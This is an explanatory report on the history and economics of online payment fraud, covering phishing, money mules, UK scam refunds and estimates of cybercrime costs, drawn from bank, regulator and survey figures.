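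Celent's forecast of a fall from 3% in 2000 to 2% by 2004 is easier to check because it gave a starting point and a year. CyberSource's figure for 2004 was 1.8%. The two are reasonably comparable, since both measure merchants' losses as a share of their online sales. Celent was close but slightly too pessimistic. It expected the rate to fall by a third, while CyberSource's fell by half. Celent also expected no visible improvement for at least two years, but CyberSource's rate was already below 2% by 2003.

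In *Online Payment Fraud*, Celent's announcement of the report, Hickman (2000) expected the card networks to develop a workable solution that would catch on within three to five years. The forecast depended on the networks' efforts. By January 2002, according to Gartner, shoppers were beginning to use the card companies' new protections, so this condition was at least partly met. That does not prove that the protections lowered the rate.

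Celent also looks right only by the merchants' measure. Gartner estimated that the rate was already well below 2% in 2001, and by Visa's estimate it had never been close to 3%. If merchant surveys exaggerated fraud in 2000 as much as they seem to now, Celent's and CyberSource's figures could both be far too high even though they agree.

The same problem affects any judgement of whether ordinary shoppers' fears were accurate. Jupiter reported that consumers thought fraud was about 12 times as common online as offline, and used Visa's figures to argue that the true ratio was only three or four. But Gartner put the ratio at 19, and American Banker gave Celent's estimate as 30. Either would mean shoppers had underestimated the risk. Visa's figures are probably the better guide to a typical purchase, since they cover actual payments, but a small shop selling software might have found Celent's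 estimate closer to its own experience.

### How a low rate can go with record numbers of cases

Total losses in Britain fell by 4% between 2016 and 2025. Implied card spending rose by 42%, but the fraud rate (losses as a share of spending) fell by 32%. The number of cases more than doubled, but the average loss per case fell by just over half. The record number of cases is therefore consistent with a lower fraud rate and a nearly unchanged total.

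The warning that paying online was too dangerous to be practical has not held up, judging by the fraud rate. In Europe, thieves now take about €1 of every €1,100 that people spend remotely by card, and shops can trade at that level. The warning looks more reasonable for the typical small merchant in 2000. If such a shop did lose 3% or more of its sales to fraud, the losses could have taken most or all of its profit.

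Judging by the total amount stolen, the fear that online payment would make criminals rich was largely right. Remote purchase fraud on British cards alone brings in more than £400 million a year, a sum that has hardly changed since 2016 even though the fraud rate has fallen. Criminals keep only part of this because turning card numbers into money has its own costs.

Criminals made fraudulent remote purchases on 3.2 million British cards in 2025, or about six a minute. Banks refund almost all of these losses, but customers still have to report the charge and wait for a new card. Part of the increase in cases comes from people paying by card more often, so a higher count does not necessarily mean that each payment has become riskier.

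In Europe, about one remote card payment in 1,470 was fraudulent in 2024. If fraud were spread evenly, someone who made 100 remote payments a year could expect one fraudulent payment about every 15 years. Thieves often use the same card several times, so most people would go longer between incidents, and a few would have several fraudulent charges at once.

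## Fraud against bank accounts, and customers deceived into paying

A thief who gets into a bank account can empty it in one go, whereas stolen card numbers lead to many small losses, which banks usually refund. The press and bankers feared such thefts from accounts after the Prestel break-in of the 1980s, and by the 2000s criminals were getting into customers' accounts in large numbers. They mostly used passwords obtained from the customers instead of breaking into the banks' computers.

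### From AOL passwords to bank passwords

Phishing began largely as a way for teenagers to get online for free. Rekouche (2011), in *Early Phishing*, recalls how it worked in 1994, when he was 16 and the dial-up service America Online (AOL) charged $3.50 an hour. He and a friend would open an account with false billing details and give it an official-sounding name such as BillingDept. Posing as customer service, they would then privately message everyone in the chat rooms where AOL placed new subscribers, asking for their passwords because of a supposed problem with AOL's records. AOL usually closed the account within five minutes, but by then some newcomers had replied. When AOL blocked names containing words such as "billing", the attackers replaced the lowercase Ls with capital Is.

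In January 1995 Rekouche built the trick into AOHell, a program that sent the messages automatically and could reach 200 to 300 people before AOL reacted. A help file explained phishing to users who knew little about computers, and they launched thousands of attacks that year. By September other programmers had written dozens of similar tools. AOL could have made these attacks much harder by checking payment details before it activated an account, as smaller services did. One of its vice presidents said the company had made a "business decision" to accept throwaway accounts.

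Rekouche is describing his own program and may overstate its importance. History of Information dates the first recorded use of the word "phishing" to January 1996 and says that AOL's hackers turned to phishing after the company blocked made-up card numbers. Rekouche says they were phishing well before that, and the word was already in AOHell's windows and help file.

In the early 2000s organised criminals took over phishing and used it to steal money. It reached more people than the keyboard monitoring that Borenstein had warned about in 1996. *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?* (Li, Ranieri and colleagues, 2017) counted 12.4 million potential victims of ready-made phishing kits in the year to March 2017, compared with 788,000 for off-the-shelf keyloggers. These figures cover online accounts of all kinds and exclude malware custom-built to attack banks.

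### Zeus and the shortage of mules

Zeus was the best-known malware of that kind. Once it infected a computer, often through an e-mail attachment or a link, it recorded the customer's bank log-in details and sent them to the criminals. It captured them before the browser encrypted them, which was the weakness First Virtual had demonstrated.

One gang used these details to log in and send money to accounts it controlled, often emptying the victim's account within minutes, according to SC Magazine. The FBI said the gang had stolen $70 million over several years from hundreds of small and medium-sized American businesses (Krebs on Security, 2010). It had tried to steal $220 million, so it failed to get about two-thirds of the money.

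The gang recruited money mules to receive the stolen funds and pass them on. Officials in New York charged 92 people and arrested 39 mules, according to Krebs on Security's *Ukraine Detains 5 Individuals Tied to $70 Million in U.S. eBanking Heists* (2010). Dozens of them were Russians who had entered the country on student visas.

*Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, examines why thieves needed mules. In its argument, if a password were enough to send money out of an account irreversibly, any dishonest customer could move her savings to a secret account, report a theft and demand a refund. A bank that promises refunds therefore has to be able to reverse any transfer that requires only a password. Services such as Western Union make irreversible transfers, but the sender has to appear in person, show identification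 and sign.

A mule connects the two. He receives a transfer that the bank can reverse and sends on one that it cannot. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps 10% as commission and forwards the rest:

| | Before anyone discovers the fraud | After the bank refunds the victim and reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
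| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief ends up with the mule's money. If the mule cannot pay, one of the banks is left with the debt.

Mules were much scarcer than stolen passwords. Researchers found that a single network of infected computers had stolen 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 300,000 a year. Most mules handled only one transfer, usually of just under $10,000, so using all those passwords would have required about 300,000 mules a year. Cisco estimated that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen log-ins for every available mule. If that was even roughly right, making passwords somewhat harder to steal would have done little to reduce losses.

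Florêncio and Herley also list five thefts from American organisations, in which banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of the $5 million taken. These cases came from Krebs's reporting and are not a representative sample. The argument applies only to American consumers, and the paper overstates their legal protection because it omits the higher liability limits for customers who report a loss late. Businesses did not have this protection, which made them better targets for gangs like the one that used Zeus.

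### What break-ins cost in Britain

British banks publish the losses from criminals who get into customers' accounts and transfer money out. UK Finance calls this remote banking fraud:

| Year | Internet banking | Mobile app | Telephone banking | Total | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £101.8m | £5.7m | £29.6m | £137.0m | 33,392 |
| 2018 | £123.0m | £7.9m | £22.0m | £152.9m | 31,797 |
| 2021 | £158.3m | £25.8m | £15.5m | £199.5m | 88,450 |
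| 2024 | £77.8m | £49.0m | £16.7m | £143.5m | 33,788 |
| 2025 | £52.6m | £43.9m | £7.9m | £104.4m | 37,646 |

The total fell by 27% in 2025 to its lowest level since 2014, and losses through internet banking were the lowest since 2011. Part of the fall in internet banking fraud comes from customers switching to mobile apps, but losses through internet banking and apps together also fell, from £184.1 million in 2021 to £96.5 million in 2025.

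Criminals do get into thousands of accounts each year, so the fear of break-ins was justified to that extent. The average loss in 2025 was about £2,800, roughly 21 times that of a fraudulent remote purchase by card. But total losses from break-ins are about a quarter of those from remote purchase fraud, and they have roughly halved in four years.

### When the customer makes the payment

When a thief uses a stolen password to make a payment, the customer can truthfully say she did not make it. In authorised push payment fraud, the criminal avoids this problem by persuading her to make the payment herself. In effect she does part of the money mule's job, because she cannot later disown the transfer. This fraud cost British customers £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024. That was 5.5 times the losses from account break-ins, up from about twice in 2020.

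UK Finance divides these cases into eight types:

| Type of scam | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £109.4m | £221.5m | 14,893 |
| Purchase (goods that never arrive) | £51.1m | £118.1m | 175,809 |
| Advance fee | £22.2m | £58.4m | 24,080 |
| Romance | £17.8m | £39.2m | 6,335 |
| Posing as the police or the victim's bank | £90.9m | £55.5m | 6,016 |
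| False invoice or changed account details | £68.8m | £41.3m | 2,305 |
| Posing as another organisation | £55.8m | £36.9m | 18,435 |
| Posing as the victim's chief executive | £4.8m | £5.6m | 197 |

Losses at least doubled in the four types of scam where the victim intends to pay the criminal but is wrong about what the payment is for. In the other four, the victim is usually trying to pay a genuine payee or protect their own money, and losses fell by 37% overall. Investment scams, at a record £221.5 million, made up 38% of all losses but only 6% of cases.

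Computer Weekly's *UK Finance 'shocked but not surprised' by rise in fraud* reports over 280,000 cases. That must be a mistake, because the article also reports a 7% increase, and 7% more than the 231,474 cases in 2024 is about 248,000. The table adds up to 248,070.

An investment scam typically goes like this:

1. The victim sees an advertisement on social media that promises high returns, perhaps on cryptocurrency. Other victims get a phone call and hear that the offer is about to end.
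2. She logs in to her own bank with her own password and, if the bank asks for it, a second proof of identity. The bank is checking whether she is the real customer, and she is.
3. She enters the name and account number that the criminal gave her. The bank compares the name with the one on the receiving account, a check called Confirmation of Payee. The names match if the criminal has told her the name in which the account really is held.
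4. The bank may show her a warning about scams. She thinks she is dealing with a genuine investment firm, so she continues.
5. Her first payment is small and does not look unusual. Later payments are larger. The average case in 2025 involved about four payments and nearly £15,000.
6. She realises what has happened months or even years later.

Some criminals have the victim move the money to an account in her own name at a different company before sending it on, so her bank sees a customer paying herself.

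Because the real customer authorises the payment, the customer's bank can catch the fraud only by judging whether the payment makes sense. It can compare the payment with the customer's past behaviour, hold it and ask questions. The receiving bank can watch for a new account that suddenly receives money from strangers.

Fraudulent bank transfers are also growing in the rest of Europe. According to the EBA and ECB, they totalled about €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24% in a year. More than half of this involved criminals manipulating the payer. Customers bore around 85% of the losses, compared with 38% for card fraud.

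Fraud made up about 0.001% of the value of transfers, or €1 in every €100,000, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for cards. The rate is so low partly because total transfers, about €250 trillion (€2.5 billion of fraud divided by 0.001%), include very large payments between companies. It is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone paying a builder or a supposed investment adviser.

Transfers confirmed by two proofs of identity had a higher fraud rate than other transfers. The EBA and ECB think this is because banks tend to require the second proof for larger or riskier payments. Deception may also contribute, since a deceived customer will willingly supply both proofs.

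### The British rule that banks must refund victims

Until October 2024, a British victim's chances of a refund depended heavily on their bank. Many large banks had signed a voluntary code, and in 2023 they refunded 68% of the money their customers lost to these scams. Most other payment companies refunded far less, 17% on average. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees Britain's payment networks, made refunds compulsory on 7 October 2024.

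Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, sets out the terms of the refund rule. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that make transfers within the UK. The victim's bank must normally refund the money within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse if the customer was too careless, unless a vulnerability affected her ability to protect herself. The rule does not cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges.

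The bank that received the money must pay half of the refund. Previously, it generally paid nothing when a criminal used one of its accounts, and some firms received 25 to 40 times as much scam money as others in proportion to their total payments. A mule account can now cost the bank that hosts it a lot of money. If a shortage of mules still limits thieves, it makes sense to put this pressure on banks.

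Frontier Economics estimates that scam losses over Faster Payments, the network for near-instant transfers, were about 21% (£73 million a year) lower in the rule's first year than in 2023. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The five firms with the highest rates of scam money received relative to their size cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

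This pattern suggests that the rule worked, because the firms with the most to lose improved the most, but firms with unusually high fraud in one period would probably have moved closer to the average anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluation concludes that the rule caused at least part of the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* goes further, saying that the fall was "due to the policy".

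Critics have raised several objections:

- **Carelessness.** If customers expect a refund, they may take less care or invent claims. There is little sign of this so far. Banks rejected about 3% of claims for lack of caution and 0.2% because the customer was the fraudster, although some firms suspect more false claims than they can prove. Only about a quarter of adults had heard of the rule, so most could hardly have changed their behaviour because of it.
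- **Displacement.** Criminals can switch to payments that the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. Cryptocurrency scams were already growing before the rule, so it cannot be responsible for all of this.
- **Cost.** Banks and payment companies spend an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on extra fraud prevention and administration. For one firm, refund costs alone rose by the equivalent of 2.6% of revenue.
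- **The wrong target.** UK Finance argues that refunds do not stop the fraud, because the criminals keep the money. It wants technology and telephone companies to contribute, since 66% of cases start online and 17% by phone or text. The online cases account for only 32% of losses, which weakens the argument a little.

Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year. In a less favourable calculation, Frontier Economics added £18 million to this benefit for scams that victims had not yet reported and subtracted £39 million for the growth in international scams, as if the rule had caused all of that growth. The result was between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

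The economic case is therefore positive but weak. The fairness case is stronger, because the victims had followed the bank's procedures and many had no practical way to detect the fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to open a formal consultation on the policy in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Why the published figures disagree

UK Finance reports that losses rose by 19% in 2025, while Frontier Economics finds that they fell by 21% after October 2024. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the victim made the payment. Victims of investment scams can take up to 18 months on average to report them, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule existed.

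The evaluation also compares its results with 2023 instead of 2024, and its estimate covers only scams that victims reported within six months. It therefore does not show whether investment scams, the costliest type, have become more or less common under the rule.

The banks' figures allow a rough check of the 21% decline. Excluding investment scams, total losses were £351.9 million in 2023 and £354.9 million in 2025, while losses on international payments grew from £25.9 million to £69.6 million. If none of the international losses came from investment scams, domestic losses from the other types fell by about 12%. This supports the finding of a decline but suggests a smaller one. The two sets of figures cover different customers and payment systems, so they should not match exactly.

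Refund rates vary even more, because each one leaves out different cases:

| Share refunded | Share of what |
|---|---|
| 61% | All losses in 2025, including those of businesses and on payments abroad (UK Finance) |
| 65% | Consumers' losses over Faster Payments after the rule began, including many the rule does not cover (Frontier Economics) |
| 88% | Losses in claims that qualified for a refund, October 2024 to March 2026 |

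The 88% comes from the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) and amounts to £316 million. It excludes claims that firms judged to be outside the rule, and only 301,500 of about 438,300 claims qualified. The lower figures are a better guide to a customer's chances before her claim has been assessed.

Victims describe a worse result. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) covered 506 people who said they had been victims since November 2024. Of these, 39% got all their money back and 39% got nothing. Most had lost less than £200, and 26% had not reported the fraud to anyone. Among those who got nothing back and did not ask for a refund, the most common reason for not asking was that they did not know they could. Some respondents may have confused these scams with card fraud.

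Fraud totals based on complaints differ from those based on bank records. In the United States, the FBI and the Federal Trade Commission compile their totals from complaints. These can include losses that no bank would record as fraud, such as payments in cryptocurrency or gift cards, and usually nobody has checked the amounts. The totals also miss victims who stay silent or tell only their bank. In the British survey, 56% of victims told their bank and 11% told the police, but 26% of those who lost more than £1,000 told the police. Complaint totals therefore probably miss most small frauds and capture a higher share of large ones. A rise in these totals can also mean more complaints rather than more fraud. For these reasons, they should not be added to the banks' figures or compared with them directly.

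### How much AI has added

Ruth Ray of UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, told Computer Weekly that AI "lowers the barrier to entry for criminals" and makes their scams more sophisticated. This is plausible, since a program that writes fluent messages or imitates a voice does some of the work that used to require a skilled fraudster. But she gave no figures for how many scams involved AI or how much more money they took.

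BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, says in a foreword to the UK Finance report that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62% in 2025 and phishing attempts by 140%. It does not say how many of these attempts involved AI, and better detection could also have raised the count. Frontier Economics thinks that AI would probably have increased fraud if the refund rule had not come in, but says it cannot estimate by how much.

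In 2025 losses fell in the scams where AI-generated voices and faces ought to be most useful, by 18% where criminals posed as banks or the police and by 53% where they posed as chief executives. AI might still have made these scams more convincing, with warnings and better controls more than offsetting its effect. It might also have helped criminals make the fake advertisements behind many investment scams, where losses rose by 40%. Banks do not record in these figures whether a criminal used AI, so its contribution to the £576.4 million is unknown.

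### What observers in the 1990s saw coming

Forecasters in the 1990s could have known about phishing. Rekouche and his friends were tricking AOL members out of their passwords within months of Szabo and Donelan's exchange about card numbers, and AOHell was spreading while newspapers reported on Netscape's 40-bit keys. AOL gave its customers little or no warning at the time. Phishing may have been easy to dismiss as a teenage prank, since the usual prize was free time online.

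Observers such as Stoll and the National Consumers League did recognise the older crime of taking money for goods that never arrive. Such purchase scams now make up 71% of British cases of authorised push payment fraud, but only about a fifth of the losses. Following the League's advice to pay by credit card would still prevent many of them, because the fraudsters typically persuade buyers to pay by bank transfer instead of through a website's secure payment system.

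So these observers foresaw deception but underrated it, expecting it from dishonest shops, not from criminals after people's savings. They also had less reason to worry about bank transfers than people do today, because many online banks did not yet let customers send money to another bank. In 2025, 80% of the money British victims lost to these scams went through Faster Payments, which can deliver it almost immediately.

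## Surveys of victims and estimates of the total cost

Banks record only the frauds they find out about, so their figures omit false charges that customers never notice and may omit losses for which the bank wrongly refuses a claim. They also leave out the hours victims spend sorting out their accounts, the genuine orders that shops reject for fear of fraud, and spending on security software. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps by surveying households about crime and by adding up costs from many sources.

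### Adding up the costs

In February 2011 the British government published an estimate that cybercrime cost the country £27 billion a year, or about 1.8% of GDP. It came from Detica, part of the defence contractor BAE, and attributed £21 billion to companies, mostly through espionage and stolen business secrets. Few experts believed it. The Ministry of Defence's chief scientist asked for a second opinion from a group that included Ross Anderson, who had written the 2001 textbook chapter on e-commerce. The group's reply, Anderson, Barton and colleagues' *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), divides the cost to society into three parts:

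- Direct losses are what victims suffer, such as stolen money and the time it takes to reset an account.
- Indirect losses arise because the crime exists, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds. If people avoid online banking out of fear, for example, banks have to keep more branches open.
- Defence costs include antivirus software, fraud detection and police work, but also inconvenience, such as a real message that ends up in the spam folder.

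Criminals often earn much less than their crimes cost society. The network of infected computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while worldwide spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

These are some of the group's estimates for Britain:

| Cost in Britain, around 2010 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Online card fraud | $210m |
| Phishing and malware aimed at bank accounts | $26m |
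| Customers avoiding online services out of fear | $700m |
| Merchants turning away genuine orders | $1,600m |
| Antivirus software | $170m |
| Cleaning up infected computers | $500m |
| Companies' general defences | $500m |
| Tax and welfare fraud | $13,900m |

Anderson and colleagues were confident only that their estimates were of the right order of magnitude, and they refused to print totals in case people quoted them without the caveats. They left out espionage and extortion because they found no reliable evidence of the amounts lost.

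The estimates of indirect losses are the least reliable. To estimate the loss from refused orders, the group assumed that a competent shop might turn away good orders worth 2% of its online sales, and applied that rate to about £50 billion of sales. But a customer rejected by one shop can often buy the same thing from another, so society loses much less than the value of the order. The group allowed for this kind of substitution when estimating losses from people who shopped offline out of fear, but apparently not when estimating losses from refused orders.

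The $700 million figure for lost confidence is based on a survey in which 16% of people in Britain said security worries kept them from banking online, and on an unofficial estimate that each new online customer saves a bank $70 a year. The calculation assumes 10 million such people, which is 16% of the whole population, including children. Still, some cost of this kind must be real, and if the fears were exaggerated, it is part of the cost of that exaggeration.

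Card fraud, online and in person, cost about $7 per person in Britain. Adding the indirect losses raises the total to about $44.

Defence costs also involve guesswork. The figure for companies is a twentieth of a worldwide estimate of $10 billion that the group "hazarded", and the clean-up figure draws on a consumer survey that the group thought highly unreliable. But criminals took about $114 million in Britain through all the new kinds of online crime in the group's table, and antivirus software alone cost more than that. Defence would therefore still cost more than these crimes even if the larger defence figures were badly wrong.

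The group concluded that society should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and much more on catching criminals. The advice to spend more on catching criminals is better supported, because a few gangs were behind many of the attacks and Britain spent only about $15 million a year on policing cybercrime. Losses that are low compared with spending on defences do not show that the spending is wasted, since the defences may be keeping losses low.

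Seven years later most of the same people repeated the exercise. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. They also concluded that about half of all property crime, by number and by value, was now online. Their estimates of the yearly cost per citizen had hardly moved:

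| Type of cost | Per citizen per year, in dollars or euros |
|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud, now often committed online | Low hundreds |
| Payment fraud and similar crimes that computers have transformed | Tens |
| New computer crimes | Tenths of one |
| Defence against the last two types | Tens |

In a 2019 talk, *Plus Ça Change*, co-author Richard Clayton estimated the cost of defence at about $100 per person (Clayton, 2019). The 2012 figures for Britain add up to about $20, even including the clean-up of infected computers. The comparison with new computer crimes holds with either figure, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

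### How one answer can add $10 billion

Many of the most alarming estimates came from companies that sold security. *Measuring Cybercrime* (Clayton, 2012) lists some of them, including $110 billion worldwide from Symantec and $1 trillion from McAfee. Symantec based its figure on consumer surveys, which the two Microsoft researchers who had studied money mules thought almost worthless for this purpose. Their paper, *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), takes its title from surveys in which men report several times as many female partners as women report male ones. The averages should be equal, and a few men who claim very large numbers account for most of the difference.

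Suppose researchers survey 1,000 people in a country of 200 million, so each respondent represents 200,000 people. Twenty say criminals stole money from them online. Nineteen lost $200 each, and one claims to have lost $50,000.

| Respondents | Losses in the survey | Scaled to the population |
|---|---|---|
| 19 who lost $200 each | $3,800 | $0.76 billion |
| 1 who claims $50,000 | $50,000 | $10 billion |
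| All 20 | $53,800 | $10.76 billion |

One respondent accounts for 93% of the national estimate. If he lost $5,000 and someone mistakenly recorded $50,000, the corrected estimate would be $1.76 billion. Understated losses cannot offset such an error, because a loss cannot be less than zero. The median loss is $200 in either case, so Florêncio and Herley advise readers to disregard any survey that reports an average without the median.

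The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft was similarly sensitive to a few answers. The Commission excluded two of about 5,000 respondents, one of whom had reported the theft of intellectual property worth $999,999. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion, bringing it to about $53 billion. The Commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so identity theft seemed to collapse in 2006 and then recover, whereas the series would have been nearly flat with the two answers included.

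Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer questions about crime. If 2% of the population are victims but they are five times as likely as others to respond, about 9% of respondents will be victims.

Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the cybercrime surveys they examined. This is a fair judgement of the estimated total losses, but those estimates are not always too high. A small survey will often miss the few people who lost very large sums, and its estimate may then be too low. Counts of victims are more reliable than estimates of losses, because someone who exaggerates a loss a hundredfold still counts as one victim.

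### How many people are victims

The Crime Survey for England and Wales is better suited to counting victims than most surveys. Interviewers ask people aged 16 and over about crimes in the past year, including those they never reported. In *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics estimates that there were 4.5 million incidents of fraud and 2.7 million thefts in the year to June 2026, out of 9.7 million crimes in its headline measure. Fraud was up 11% on the year before and 34% on the year to March 2017, the first with comparable figures.

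These figures are numbers of incidents, and some people experience more than one. The National Audit Office's *Progress combatting fraud* (2022) estimated that 6.6% of people experienced fraud or attempted fraud in the year to June 2022, when there were 3.8 million incidents. Only 48% of the people selected for the survey took part in the year to March 2026, although the Office for National Statistics says its review found that the low response had little effect on reliability. The survey leaves out businesses and people in care homes.

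Most fraud victims lose little. In *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), the Office for National Statistics reports that about 3 million of the 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025 involved a loss. Of these losses, 70% were below £250 and 1% were £10,000 or more. Victims got all their money back in 70% of cases. Full recovery was most common for bank and credit account fraud, at 85%, compared with 48% for consumer fraud, such as goods that never arrived, and 40% for all other fraud. In 40% of all incidents, victims said the fraud had not affected them, though 71% reported some emotional reaction, usually annoyance.

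The survey does not show a large amount of card fraud missing from bank records. It counted 2.8 million cases of bank and credit account fraud in the year to June 2026, fewer than the 3.78 million card frauds that British banks recorded in 2025. The banks' figure covers the whole UK and counts each card separately, which may explain the difference. Unrecorded cases are more likely to be frauds that do not reach a bank's claims department, such as a dispute with a dishonest seller.

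The Home Office has used the survey to estimate the total cost of fraud, online and offline. Cornwell and Watkins (2026), in *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024*, put it at £14.4 billion in England and Wales in the year to March 2024:

| | Fraud against individuals | Fraud against businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | £0.9bn | £4.2bn |
| Losses and other harm to victims | £7.2bn | £0.8bn |
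| Response, such as police and bank investigations | £1.1bn | £0.3bn |
| Total | £9.2bn | £5.2bn |

Individuals lost £3.2 billion in money. The rest of the harm to them was distress (£1.9 billion), lost work (£1.1 billion) and health care (£0.9 billion). The Home Office calculated these figures partly from the value it places on a year of healthy life. Earlier estimates for individuals were £4.7 billion for 2015–16, according to the National Audit Office, and at least £6.8 billion for 2019–20, according to the Home Office's *Fraud factsheet* (2024). Some of the increase comes from inflation and changes in method.

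The £3.2 billion is about two and a half times the losses British banks recorded in 2025 from card fraud, account break-ins and deceived customers combined. Part of the gap must be losses missing from the banks' figures, since victims report only about 14% of frauds to the police or the national reporting service and do not always tell their bank. Part may come from the survey's broader definition of fraud, which includes goods that a seller misdescribed. The size of the gap also depends on a few large losses. About 30,000 frauds a year cost the victim £10,000 or more, roughly one for every 1,600 adults, so a survey of 30,000 people would include fewer than 20 of them. Cornwell and Watkins limited the effect of any one extreme answer by grouping losses into bands and counting every loss above £40,000 as £60,000.

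Their total leaves out refused orders and lost trust, the two largest payment costs in the 2012 study. It also counts individuals' spending on their own protection as zero and excludes ransomware. It should not be read as an update of the 2012 study.

### Identity theft

Identity theft means using someone's personal details to spend or borrow in their name. Anderson and colleagues disliked the term because it suggests that the thief took the customer's identity rather than the bank's money, and so makes it easier to leave the customer with the loss. American surveys also count misuse of an existing credit card as identity theft, so adding their figures to those for card fraud would count some fraud twice.

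Early surveys suggested that the Internet played a small part in identity theft. A US Department of Justice survey of 56,480 people in 2008 found that up to 5% had been victims. Florêncio and Herley describe the usual methods as low-tech, such as stealing a wallet or swiping a card twice. Only about 4% of the victims had responded to a phishing e-mail or phone call. This seems to support the people who told nervous shoppers in the 1990s that handing a card to a waiter was riskier than using it online.

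Victims often cannot tell where a thief got their details, and a missing wallet is easier to notice than a theft from a company's computers. Surveys therefore probably overstate the share of cases that began with a stolen wallet and understate the share that began with a theft from a company, though nobody knows by how much.

More recent British figures on hacking show that the routes have changed a lot, or that victims now hear much more about them. According to the Office for National Statistics, in the year to March 2025, 28% of incidents in which someone gained access to personal information involved a company's customer database, 26% a social media or messaging account, and 16% e-mail. These figures do not show how often the intruder went on to steal money.

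The harm varies widely among victims. In the Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey, half the victims spent no more than four hours dealing with the consequences, but one in twenty spent at least 130. *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime* (Riek, Böhme and colleagues, 2016) reports that 7% of American consumers were victims in 2014, with an average loss of $1,343 and a median of $300. The paper's own survey, in six European countries, found that victims of cybercrime lost more in time than in money. Thieves who got into financial accounts caused high initial losses, but most victims received substantial compensation.

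### Crimes that moved online and crimes that are new

Some online crime would have happened without the Internet. British welfare fraud is the clearest case. After claims moved online, it took about 0.8% of spending, nearly the same share as a few years earlier, when people still claimed in person. Counting all of this fraud as harm from the Internet would be a mistake.

Card fraud is harder to classify. Thieves were already using stolen card numbers by post and telephone, but the Internet gave them more shops to use the numbers in and made it possible to steal numbers in bulk. Fake antivirus programs and networks of infected computers could not exist without computers and the Internet. But a single crime can involve both hacking and ordinary fraud. *Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2021) notes that an intruder may hack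 an e-mail account and use what is in it to commit an ordinary fraud.

The 2019 study found that half of property crime is online. This does not mean that the Internet doubled property crime, and the estimate may be too high. Clayton cited 3.5 million frauds a year in Britain and a similar number of thefts, so half of these crimes are online only if all the fraud is. The Office for National Statistics classed only 54% of frauds as cyber-related in the year to March 2019. If that share still held in 2026, about 3.2 million of 8 million thefts, frauds and computer crimes, or two-fifths, would be online.

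Anderson and colleagues also wrote in 2019 that crime had not been falling over the previous decade but "merely moving online". Later figures partly support this. Between the surveys of 2016–17 and 2026, thefts fell by about 1 million a year and frauds rose by about 1.1 million, although there is no evidence that the same criminals switched. Over a longer period, crime did fall. The survey counted 11.6 million thefts in 1995, when it did not cover fraud, compared with 8 million thefts, frauds and computer crimes combined in 2026.

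The crimes that most clearly depend on the technology have become less common among households. Incidents of computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses, fell from about 1.8 million in the year to March 2017 to 817,000 in the year to June 2026, despite a 23% rise in the last year. These figures exclude attacks on companies, where newer crimes such as ransomware do much of their damage.

### Victims, money lost and money spent

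The number of victims largely bears out the fear that online payment would expose the public to crime. England and Wales now have about nine frauds a year for every 100 adults, and a large share of them involve the Internet. But in most cases the victim loses less than £250 or nothing.

It was reasonable to fear being one of the few people who lose a large sum, though shoppers in the 1990s expected a stolen card number to be the cause. The £3.2 billion lost works out at about £65 per adult per year before refunds, which would be tolerable, but hardly anyone loses that amount. The 1% of losses at £10,000 or more add up to at least £300 million, and the people who suffer them are often victims of scams that banks do not fully refund.

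American Banker's comment had raised a concern that few others did at the time, that security might cost more than the fraud it prevented. British businesses now spend £4.2 billion a year on preventing fraud and suffer £0.8 billion in losses and other direct harm. This supports the concern but doesn't prove it, because the £0.8 billion includes only the fraud that got through. Whether the spending is worthwhile depends on how much more criminals would take without it.

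## What kept card losses down

The evidence on what works comes from comparisons between countries, periods and types of payment rather than from large controlled experiments. Much of it concerns liability rules, because whoever is liable for fraud has a reason to pay for the other defences.

### Who paid for a disputed payment

Around 1990, a customer who disputed a cash machine withdrawal was much more likely to get the money back in the United States than in Britain. An American court had accepted a customer's word over the bank's experts, and the Federal Reserve then made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was the fraudster. According to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, British bankers denied that their systems were ever at fault and told customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

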